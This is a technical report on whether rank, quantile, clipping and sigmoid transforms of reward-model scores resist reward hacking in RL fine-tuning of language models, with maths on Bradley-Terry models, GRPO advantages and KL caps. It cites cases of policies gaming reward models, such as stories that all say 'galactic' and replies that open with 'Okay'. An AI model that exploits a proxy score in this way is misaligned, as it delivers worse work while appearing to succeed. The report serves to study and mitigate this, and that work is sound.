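# Whether rank and quantile transforms of reward scores resist reward hacking

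## Reward models, policy training and reward hacking

Developers of language models and image generators usually finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. When no program can check the work, as with a story, a piece of advice or a picture, the scores come from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on the choices that people (or other AI systems) made between pairs of responses. The score is only a proxy for quality, so training can raise it without improving the work. Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*. One proposed defence keeps the reward model but replaces each response's raw score with its rank or quantile among other responses to the same prompt. An extremely high score then counts no more than any other score that ranks first. This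 report examines whether the defence works, and against which faults of the reward model.

A *hack* is a kind of response that the reward model scores far above its true quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward score kept rising over the 200 training steps, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. One story about a galactic empire is not a problem, and a reward model that scores stories one at a time cannot detect that the others share the theme. In a second task, clinical counselling, the share of replies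 opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar problem in image generation, where pictures turned unnaturally dark while their scores rose.

### From comparisons to scores

A training example for a reward model consists of a prompt $x$, the response a labeller preferred, $y^+$, and the response the labeller rejected, $y^-$. People find it much easier to choose between two responses than to give consistent marks, so the marks have to come from a statistical model of the choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

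$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the data. This loss depends only on score differences, so the scores have no natural zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

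The loss teaches the order of responses more directly than the size of the gaps between their scores. It pushes a pair's gap wider with strength $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. This strength is 0.88 when the network has the pair in the wrong order by 2 points, 0.12 when the order is right by 2 points, and below 0.01 when it is right by 5. Most of the pressure therefore goes into correcting the order. The pressure that remains keeps widening the gap, and only disagreement in the data can stop it. To learn that a gap is 3 and not 10, the network needs data in which labellers choose the lower-scored response about one time in twenty.

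Preference data rarely contain enough comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. (Public leaderboards that rank whole chatbots with the same Bradley-Terry formula have far more data per item. Their example has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.) Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an extreme case in which three responses have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the data compare the first with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, which sends the fitted gap between it and the third to plus infinity.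 If it loses, which has probability 0.27, the gap goes to minus infinity and the third response gets the highest score despite its true reward of 0.

Real reward models behave better than this, because one network scores every response and can apply what it learned from similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, such a network recovers the true gaps in reward, provided the true reward varies smoothly. But the guarantee applies to responses like those in the training data, and a policy trained to maximize the score may well produce different ones.

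More data would also not change the fact that a Bradley–Terry gap reflects how often people choose one response over another, which need not match how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts a reply that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Both win nearly every comparison, so both earn about the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum also asked labellers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. A model fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to plain choices. This is consistent with the argument, although part of the advantage arises because only the first model had trained on the kind of label used in the test. The order of two scores is based on labellers' choices, but the distance between them depends largely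 on the Bradley–Terry formula and the network's interpolation.

### Training against the score

Call the model under training the *policy*, $\pi$, and its state before reward training the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective pays for high scores and charges for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

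The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A smaller $\beta$ allows more optimisation. The problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The arbitrary constant in the scores cancels out, but the gaps do not. Suppose a hack has one chance in ten thousand under the reference policy and scores 3 points above everything else, all of which scores the same. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces the hack 0.2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$ it produces the hack 94% of the time. Leaving $\beta$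 at 1 and stretching the gap from 3 points to 12 has exactly the same effect.

Because of this exponential, it could matter whether training uses scores or ranks. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to be right up to an increasing transformation, because the order of responses is enough to find the good ones. That holds for *best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, since any transformation that preserves order leaves the choice unchanged. The argument fails for the KL-penalised objective, which also depends on the gaps between scores, so two reward models that agree on every comparison can still lead to very different policies.

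Nobody can compute the optimal policy directly for a language model, so training goes by small steps. A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the current policy samples a *group* of responses (16 in the story-writing run), and the reward model scores all of them. Every response then receives an *advantage*, the signed weight with which the step makes it more or less likely. In the standard version, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write it, this is a *z-score*:

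$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

with $\bar r$ the mean and $s_r$ the standard deviation of the group's scores. The full update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, clips that ratio so that no single step goes far, and usually subtracts a KL penalty.

Standard GRPO already removes the scale of the reward model's scores but keeps their relative spacing within a group. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 give the same advantages. In both groups, the top response's advantage is well above the next one's. Ranking removes the spacing as well. Some variants, including Dr. GRPO and the setup of Baldo and colleagues, subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so scale still matters. A comparison between "raw" and ranked rewards therefore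 depends a good deal on which kind of raw reward the experimenter started from.

### What counts as reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the score being optimised, and the *true reward* is the quality that score stands for. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap of a response as its true reward minus its proxy reward. They define reward hacking as optimisation that moves probability towards responses with high proxy reward and low true reward. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, the size of the proxy gap means little on its own. Experimenters therefore look for a proxy reward that keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The "true" reward in such an experiment is itself a substitute, often a benchmark or a stronger judge.

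Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy is an improvement under one reward but makes things worse under the other. They then prove that hackability is almost impossible to avoid over the set of all policies. The only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same value.

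Even if a proxy reward ranks every response correctly, raising its average can lower the average true reward, because a policy mixes responses. Suppose a bad, a decent and an excellent response have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10, and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the decent response averages 6 on true reward and 1 on the proxy, while one that gives the bad and excellent responses half the time each averages 5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. Replacing the proxy scores with evenly spaced ranks of 0, 1 and 2 does not prevent this, because a policy that gives the excellent response 55% of the time and the bad one 45% of the time has a higher average rank than the decent policy (1.1 to 1) but a lower average true reward (5.5 to 6).

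The formal definition is therefore too strict to decide between scores and ranks, since both count as hackable under it. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking, because that depends on the policies training reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a run in which true reward rises and then loses half its gain does not count as reward hacking. The looser sense, in which the proxy rises while true reward stays flat or falls, suits this question better, because a defence that only delays the fall should get some credit.

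### Three kinds of error

Everything so far treats the reward model as simply imperfect. For rank and quantile transforms it matters a great deal how it is imperfect, since a transform that keeps only the order can correct some mistakes and not others. Three kinds need separating, here with three responses A, B and C to one prompt:

| Kind of error | True quality of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
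| Magnitude | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Ordering | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 9 |
| Near-tie | 3, 3, 1 | 3.02, 3.00, 1 |

In a *magnitude error*, the reward model ranks the responses correctly but gets the size of the gaps between their scores wrong. Suppose A's true reward is 1 point higher than B's, but the reward model scores it 7 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised optimum then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1,100, where the true rewards would multiply them by 2.7. A really is the best response, so the policy moves in the right direction but too far. The damage comes from lost variety, or from mixtures like the coin toss above. Gaps can also be too small. Liu and colleagues show that when labellers must pick a winner even between responses they consider equal, the fitted gaps shrink by a bounded amount, and the order never reverses.

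An *ordering error* places a worse response above a better one. C is the worst of the three and scores highest, so it is a hack in the full sense. Such errors are common. In *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four. The best model overall did so on 78% of mathematics prompts but only 66% of prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. On the other third, it gave the top score to a response that broke the instruction. Ordering errors are also hard to remove. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs aimed at the hacks they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the next policy's hacks were mostly different.

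Plain accuracy figures count all ordering errors alike, but the errors differ in how they affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as harmful, benign or beneficial. In its simplified setting, with one prompt and exact gradients, a wrong score has a negligible effect if the starting policy almost never produces the response. For this to hold, the response's starting probability must be exponentially small in the length of training. An error can even help if a low score keeps the policy from settling on a mediocre response.

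A *near-tie error* occurs when a reward model gives slightly different scores to responses of equal quality. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct and "brown" is not, so a 0.02-point difference between red and green means nothing. Malik and colleagues included questions of this sort to check that the spread in scores among correct answers stays smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. Near-ties are also common in ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues cite a user who wants to buy a men's suit and does not know where to start. One reply asks about the price range, and the other asks about measurements. Across ten reward models trained on the same data, the average gap between the two replies' scores was 0.00019, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so which reply scores higher depends on which model is used.

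## How rank and quantile transforms change a score

A transform that keeps only the order of the scores has to compare each response's score with the scores of other responses. A *quantile reward* uses a fixed sample of responses from the reference policy for this comparison, while a *group rank reward* uses the rest of the response's own group.

### Quantiles against the reference policy

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, build their reward out of single comparisons. Take a response $y$ and a comparison response $z$ to the same prompt, and let

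$$w(y,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) > r(x,z) \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } r(x,y) = r(x,z) \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x,y) < r(x,z). \end{cases}$$

The quantile reward is the average of this over the responses that the reference policy would give:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[w(y,z)\big].$$

With no ties, a value of 0.8 means that the response outscores 80% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The average of $C$ over a policy's responses is that policy's win rate against the reference policy, with the reward model as judge. Training on the quantile reward therefore favours frequent wins, regardless of their margin.

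The quantile reward always lies between 0 and 1. A higher-scoring response never gets a lower quantile than a lower-scoring one, but the two can tie. For example, if everything the reference policy writes for a prompt scores below 1.5, responses that score 1.6 and 9.0 both get a quantile reward of 1.

Balashankar and colleagues also prove that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the quantiles unchanged. Such rescalings include doubling every score, cubing it, or adding a different constant for each prompt. Two reward models that agree on every comparison therefore give identical quantile rewards. This removes magnitude errors, but it also removes accurate information about the gaps between scores, so a response's quantile doesn't show whether it is far better than the next one or only slightly better.

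They also prove that the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt and under every reward model. This is nearly true by definition, since a tenth of the responses must fall in the top tenth. But the proof assumes that no two responses tie, which is false when a language model gives the same response more than once. Suppose the reference policy gives the same one-line answer half the time, and every other response scores lower. That answer beats half of the comparison responses and ties with the other half, so its quantile is only 0.75 even though it has the highest score.

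The even spread matters because raw scores are distributed differently from prompt to prompt. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogues, and plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts, the points fell well off a straight line, by amounts that varied with the prompt. A prompt with widely spread raw scores influences training more than one with a narrow spread. Quantiles prevent this difference in spread by starting every prompt with the same range.

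Computing $C$ exactly would take infinitely many reference responses. In practice Balashankar and colleagues draw $K$ of them per prompt before training begins, sort their scores, and look up where each new response falls. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

for every possible response at once. They use $K = 100$, which keeps the error below about 0.14 with 95% probability. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

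Any increasing function of the quantile still depends only on the order of the scores. Balashankar and colleagues use such functions to suit the reward to how responses will be selected. For example, they recommend a reward of $e^{10C}$, where $C$ is the quantile, when users will draw four responses and keep the best. Under that function, a rise from the 90th percentile to the top is worth about 150 times as much as a rise from the 40th to the 50th. Whoever designs the transform therefore has to decide how much first place is worth, even after discarding the score gaps. The simplest choice is to use the quantile unchanged, which spaces the ranks evenly.

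### Ranks within the group

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, skip the reward and set the advantage directly from the response's place in its group. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response $i$ among $G$ responses, with 1 for the highest score, then

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i) - 1)}{G-1}.$$

The best response in a group gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Choi and colleagues chose these endpoints to match two standard deviations of a standardised variable. They train with groups of eight, so each step is 0.57.

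The *group win rate* is the share of the other group members that a response beats:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} w(y_i, y_j) = \frac{G - \rho(i)}{G-1},$$

where the second equality holds if there are no ties. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use the right-hand form as a reward for open-ended writing. A model that compares responses two at a time can also supply the wins directly, without any scores, which is how Pref-GRPO works.

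These two constructions are the same thing in different units, because GOPO's advantage equals $4W_i - 2$. If win rates go into standard GRPO as rewards, the resulting z-scores, or *standardised win rates*, differ from GOPO's advantages only by the constant factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}},$$

which is 1.31 for groups of eight. The constant has practical effects, though. GOPO's advantages are 31% larger than standardised ones, so the reward counts for more against the KL penalty. Choi and colleagues calculate that the random part of the gradient has a mean square 1.71 times that of GRPO, and they connect this with the faster growth of the KL divergence in their runs. An experiment that swaps z-scores for GOPO's ranks and leaves all other settings alone therefore changes how hard the policy is optimising, as well as what it is optimising.

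A response's group win rate, averaged over many groups, is its quantile among the *current* policy's responses. This is the formula from *InfAlign*, except that the comparison policy is the current one, which changes during training.

### Eight scores, one of them extreme

Suppose the reward model gives the eight responses in a group scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 9.0. The table shows the advantages under each method, and the z-scores if the top score is 90 instead.

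| Score | z-score, top = 9.0 | z-score, top = 90 | Win rate | Standardised win rate | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.49 | −0.39 | 0 | −1.53 | −2.00 |
| 1.1 | −0.46 | −0.38 | 0.14 | −1.09 | −1.43 |
| 1.2 | −0.42 | −0.38 | 0.29 | −0.65 | −0.86 |
| 1.3 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.43 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| 1.4 | −0.34 | −0.37 | 0.57 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| 1.5 | −0.30 | −0.37 | 0.71 | +0.65 | +0.86 |
| 1.6 | −0.26 | −0.37 | 0.86 | +1.09 | +1.43 |
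| Top | +2.64 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.53 | +2.00 |

Multiplying the top score by ten leaves the three rank columns unchanged. The top response's z-score barely changes either, going from 2.64 to 2.65, but the other z-scores move closer together. The z-scores of the worst and second-best responses are 0.23 apart when the top score is 9.0 and 0.02 apart when it is 90.

Z-scores and ranks also give some responses advantages of opposite sign. The responses that scored 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 each beat at least half of the rest of the group, but their advantages are negative under z-scores, so the step makes them less likely. Ranking makes all three more likely. The top response gets all of the upward push under z-scores and 44% of it under ranks.

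The standardised win rates in the table are the z-scores the group would have had if the top response had scored 1.7, because ranking treats the scores as evenly spaced, whatever their real spacing.

Quantile rewards for these eight responses depend on the stored sample. If the reference policy's scores on this prompt are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the first five responses get 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the last three all get 1. The response that scored 9.0 therefore gets the same reward as the one that scored 1.5, whereas both group methods still give it a clearly higher reward.

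### The limit on a z-score

The top response's z-score barely moved because it had almost nowhere left to go. An extreme score raises the group's standard deviation along with its own distance from the mean, and the two effects nearly cancel. To see the limit, write $d_i = r_i - \bar r$ for each response's distance from the group mean. These distances sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ of them must add up to $-d_1$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it then comes to $d_1^2/(G-1)$. Hence

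$$s_r^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i d_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\left(d_1^2 + \frac{d_1^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d_1^2}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |A_1| = \frac{|d_1|}{s_r} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

Paul Samuelson published this inequality in 1968. For a group of eight, the limit is $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.646$. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) applies the inequality to the related question of how far noise can inflate the best-looking of several options.

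Standard GRPO therefore already caps the credit that an extreme score can earn, so ranking is mostly not what stops a score of 90 from dominating the update, though it is sometimes presented that way. The outlier instead harms the other responses by making their advantages nearly equal. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives that as one reward grows without limit, its advantage tends to $\sqrt{G-1}$ and all the others tend to $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. The paper measures the remaining contrast between the other responses as the root-mean-square difference between their advantages. In the eight-score example, this contrast would be 1.33 with a top score of 1.7, 0.12 with a top score of 9.0, and 0.01 with a top score of 90. Standardised win rates keep it at 1.33 in all three cases. That contrast may not be useful, however,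 because it rests on score differences of 0.1 point that may not mean anything.

A very low outlier causes the same problem in the opposite direction. If one response in the group breaks off halfway and scores −90, the other seven all get about +0.38, and the training step reinforces mediocre and good responses about equally.

With pass/fail rewards, the arithmetic in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each passing response an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ when $k$ out of $N$ responses pass. A lone pass therefore gets $\sqrt{N-1}$, the same limit that an outlier's advantage approaches as its score grows. An extreme outlier in effect reduces the group's scores to one pass and $N-1$ failures. This is reasonable when one proof is correct and seven are wrong, but not when seven short stories vary in quality and an eighth gets its high score through a flaw in the reward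 model.

The cap depends on the implementation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates advantages with a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$, which lowers the cap for eight responses to 2.47. Dr. GRPO and the other variants that skip the division have no cap. In the example, their top advantage is 6.7 with a score of 9.0 and 77.6 with a score of 90, while neighbouring advantages among the other responses stay 0.1 apart. Compared with these variants, ranking does remove the extra credit for an extreme score.

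The cap also loosens as groups get larger, which is less obvious from the eight-score example. The largest standardised win rate is $\sqrt{3(G-1)/(G+1)}$, which never exceeds 1.73, but the limit on a z-score grows without end:

| Group size | Largest possible z-score | Largest standardised win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 1.63 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 1.71 |
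| 200 | 14.11 | 1.72 |

The last row is realistic. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a training setup for language-model agents that standardises over every step of every attempt at a task, pooling up to about 200 samples. The largest possible advantage in a pool of 200 is about 14, and the measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction. In pools of that size, ranking would reduce the outlier's credit and restore the contrast among the other samples.

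In a group of two responses, ranks and z-scores differ only by a constant factor. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the GRPO advantage is then just the sign of the score difference. Scores of 1.0 and 9.0 give −1 and +1, and so do scores of 1.00 and 1.01. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same observation. GOPO gives −2 and +2, so switching a two-response GRPO run to ranks only doubles the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun also show that as the group grows very large, the GRPO objective becomes the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Standard GRPO therefore uses only the ranking in a group of two, and depends more on the size of the score differences as the group grows.

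### Clipping and sigmoid rewards

Ranking is one of several ways to put a limit on a reward. The simplest alternative is a ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, test a fixed one, $\min(r, 5.0)$, and also a moving band,

$$\text{clip}(r,\; \mu - s,\; \mu + s),$$

which pulls any score outside the band back to its nearest edge. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Both transforms treat everything beyond the limit as equal and leave the score gaps inside it as they were.

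The limit is hard to choose because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. A ceiling of 5.0 may be strict under one reward model and never apply under another. The moving band adapts to the scale, but it also drifts upwards as the policy's scores rise. In standard GRPO, a loose ceiling also has very little effect. Cutting the 9.0 in the example to 5.0 lowers its z-score only from 2.64 to 2.62. A ceiling of 2.0, just above the other scores, lowers it to 2.06 and spreads the other seven from −1.30 to +0.71. Fu and colleagues tested clipping with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that estimates advantages with a separate network. A ceiling has more effect in PPO because PPO does not standardise scores within a group.

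Their own proposal is a sigmoid reward:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big),$$

with $M$ responses from the reference policy, ten by default. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to that reference response. The formula is very close to the quantile reward. Replace the smooth curve $\sigma$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 where the scores are equal, and the result is exactly the estimate of $C$ from $M$ stored samples. The sigmoid reward is, in this sense, a *soft win rate*, in which a narrow win counts for slightly more than half and a wide one for nearly 1.

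If a single reference response scores 1.3, the sigmoid rewards in the example run from 0.43 for the worst response to 0.57 for the second-best, and the top response gets 0.9995. Raising the top response's score to 90 adds less than 0.0005 to its reward. If standard GRPO then turns these rewards into z-scores, the top response gets +2.55 and the others range from −0.80 to +0.07. This separates the other responses more than raw scores do, but much less than ranks do.

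Unlike ranks, sigmoid rewards depend on the scale of the scores. If another reward model ordered the responses identically but made every gap ten times larger, the worst response's reward would fall from 0.43 to 0.05 and the second-best's would rise from 0.57 to 0.95. A sigmoid therefore limits the effect of a magnitude error but does not remove it. Its advantage over ranks is that two responses with nearly equal scores always get nearly equal rewards.

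*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar, earlier reward with a logarithm in front, $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. For helpfulness, it sets $r_{\text{ref}}$ at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. Its example compares two responses that would beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. With the transformed scores, it multiplies them by 1.01. The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, because far below the reference it falls point for point with the raw score. A response 90 points below the reference gets about −90, and in a group of eight it would shrink the differences among the other seven just as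 a raw score does.

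## The case for resistance: a very high score earns no extra credit

The argument that ranking resists reward hacking has three premises:

1. Hacks tend to score far above every other response.
2. The higher a response scores, the more strongly training favours it.
3. Ranking removes the excess, because no response can do better than first place.

If all three claims are true, a hack gains less from ranked rewards than from raw ones. The claims about training and ranking mostly hold, with some conditions. The claim that hacks are outliers has much weaker support, and the size of the benefit of ranking depends on it.

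### What a high score is worth in training

The KL-penalised optimum is exponential in the score, so at $\beta = 0.1$ every extra point multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that, if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the normalising constant $Z(x)$ at that $\beta$ would take about $10^{40}$ reference responses. It would take that many because the exponential puts nearly all the weight in $Z(x)$ on responses too rare to turn up in a smaller sample.

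Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of score size separately from order. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO against an even smaller reward model, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. In some runs they raised the size of every score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 0.5 into 0.004 without changing the order of the responses. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed. This divergence became clearer as the power increased.

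Quantile rewards would have been identical in all these runs, so ranking would have completely undone the stretching. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and instead replaced the KL penalty with a stricter one. Stretching the scores also weakens a fixed KL penalty relative to the reward, so part of the collapse may come from stronger optimisation in general rather than from outliers.

In PPO runs with Gemma2-2B, Fu and colleagues found that a lower fixed ceiling on the reward reduced hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, with a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate. But some limits did not help. The policy trained with their moving clipping band won none of its comparisons with its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a policy trained on raw scores won 0.4%. This is probably because the band drifts upward, so higher scores keep earning more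 reward.

Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward also helped less under GRPO than under PPO. They link this to the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which very large rewards make unreliable. If so, some of the benefit of a bounded reward in PPO comes from steadier training and would appear even if the reward model had no errors. Standard GRPO has less to gain because it has no such network and already caps an outlier's z-score.

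### The cap on a quantile reward

With a quantile reward, the KL-penalised optimum has an exact limit on how much any response can gain. Putting the quantile $C$ in place of the raw score gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{C(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

$Z$ is normally a sum over every possible response, but the even spread of quantiles turns it into a simple integral, provided no two scores tie. Matrenok and colleagues build their training method on this formula. The ratio is largest for a response that outscores everything the reference policy writes, with $C = 1$:

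$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)} = \frac{1/\beta}{1 - e^{-1/\beta}} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whatever its score. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that every response above the 77th percentile becomes more likely at this $\beta$, so the gains are spread across many responses. That share shrinks to the top 5% at $\beta = 0.01$ and the top 1% at $\beta = 0.001$.

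Suppose that a hack fills the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's responses. Its share at the optimum is the integral of the ratio over that top fraction:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-q/\beta}}{1 - e^{-1/\beta}} \approx 1 - e^{-q/\beta}.$$

For a hack that starts at 0.1% of responses, this comes to 1% at $\beta = 0.1$, 9.5% at $\beta = 0.01$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.001$. Under raw scores, if the same hack scores 3 points above otherwise equal responses, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce a response without the hack only about once in ten billion responses.

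That comparison is too generous to ranking. The raw scores span 3 points and the quantiles only 1, so the same $\beta$ allows more optimisation with raw scores. It is fairer to compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence:

| $\beta$ with quantile reward | Largest multiplier | KL divergence | Hack's share, quantile reward | Hack's share, raw scores, same KL |
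|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 90% |

The advantage of ranking is still large in the first two rows. With raw scores, the policy can raise its average only by producing the hack more often, because everything else scores the same. With quantile rewards, it can also raise its average by producing more of the many ordinary responses that rank well.

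The cap slows the hack's spread but doesn't prevent it. As a rule of thumb, a hack reaches 63% of responses when $\beta$ falls to the hack's starting frequency, so a hack that fills the top tenth of responses gets there at $\beta = 0.1$. Matrenok and colleagues got their best results on general chat at $\beta = 0.0003$, where the cap is about 3,300 and the 0.1% hack would make up 96% of responses at the optimum. They also show that several rounds of training add up, so ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, each starting from the previous policy and using the same rewards, have the same optimum as one round at 0.01. Without a KL penalty, there is no cap.

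Not every transform that keeps only the order of the scores has a cap. Matrenok and colleagues list one that converts the quantiles into a normal distribution. Its rewards have no upper limit, so the multiplier has none either. The plain quantile reward has a cap because its values are evenly spaced up to a limit of 1.

Ties can also break the cap. Suppose the hack again makes up 0.1% of responses, and the other 99.9% have exactly the same score. If each tie counts as half a win, the ordinary responses have a quantile of about 0.5 and the hack has a quantile of nearly 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the hack becomes 129 times as likely, and its share is 13%, compared with 1% without ties. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, so the ordinary responses get 0.999 and the hack gains almost nothing. A single brilliant response among equally mediocre ones would also gain almost nothing under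 this rule. Exact ties are rare with a reward model that gives fine-grained scores, but they would be common with a judge that gives marks from 1 to 10.

The cap also applies to good responses. If the top 0.1% consists of excellent answers, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises their share only to 1%. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often the highest scores are mistakes.

### When a KL penalty alone fails

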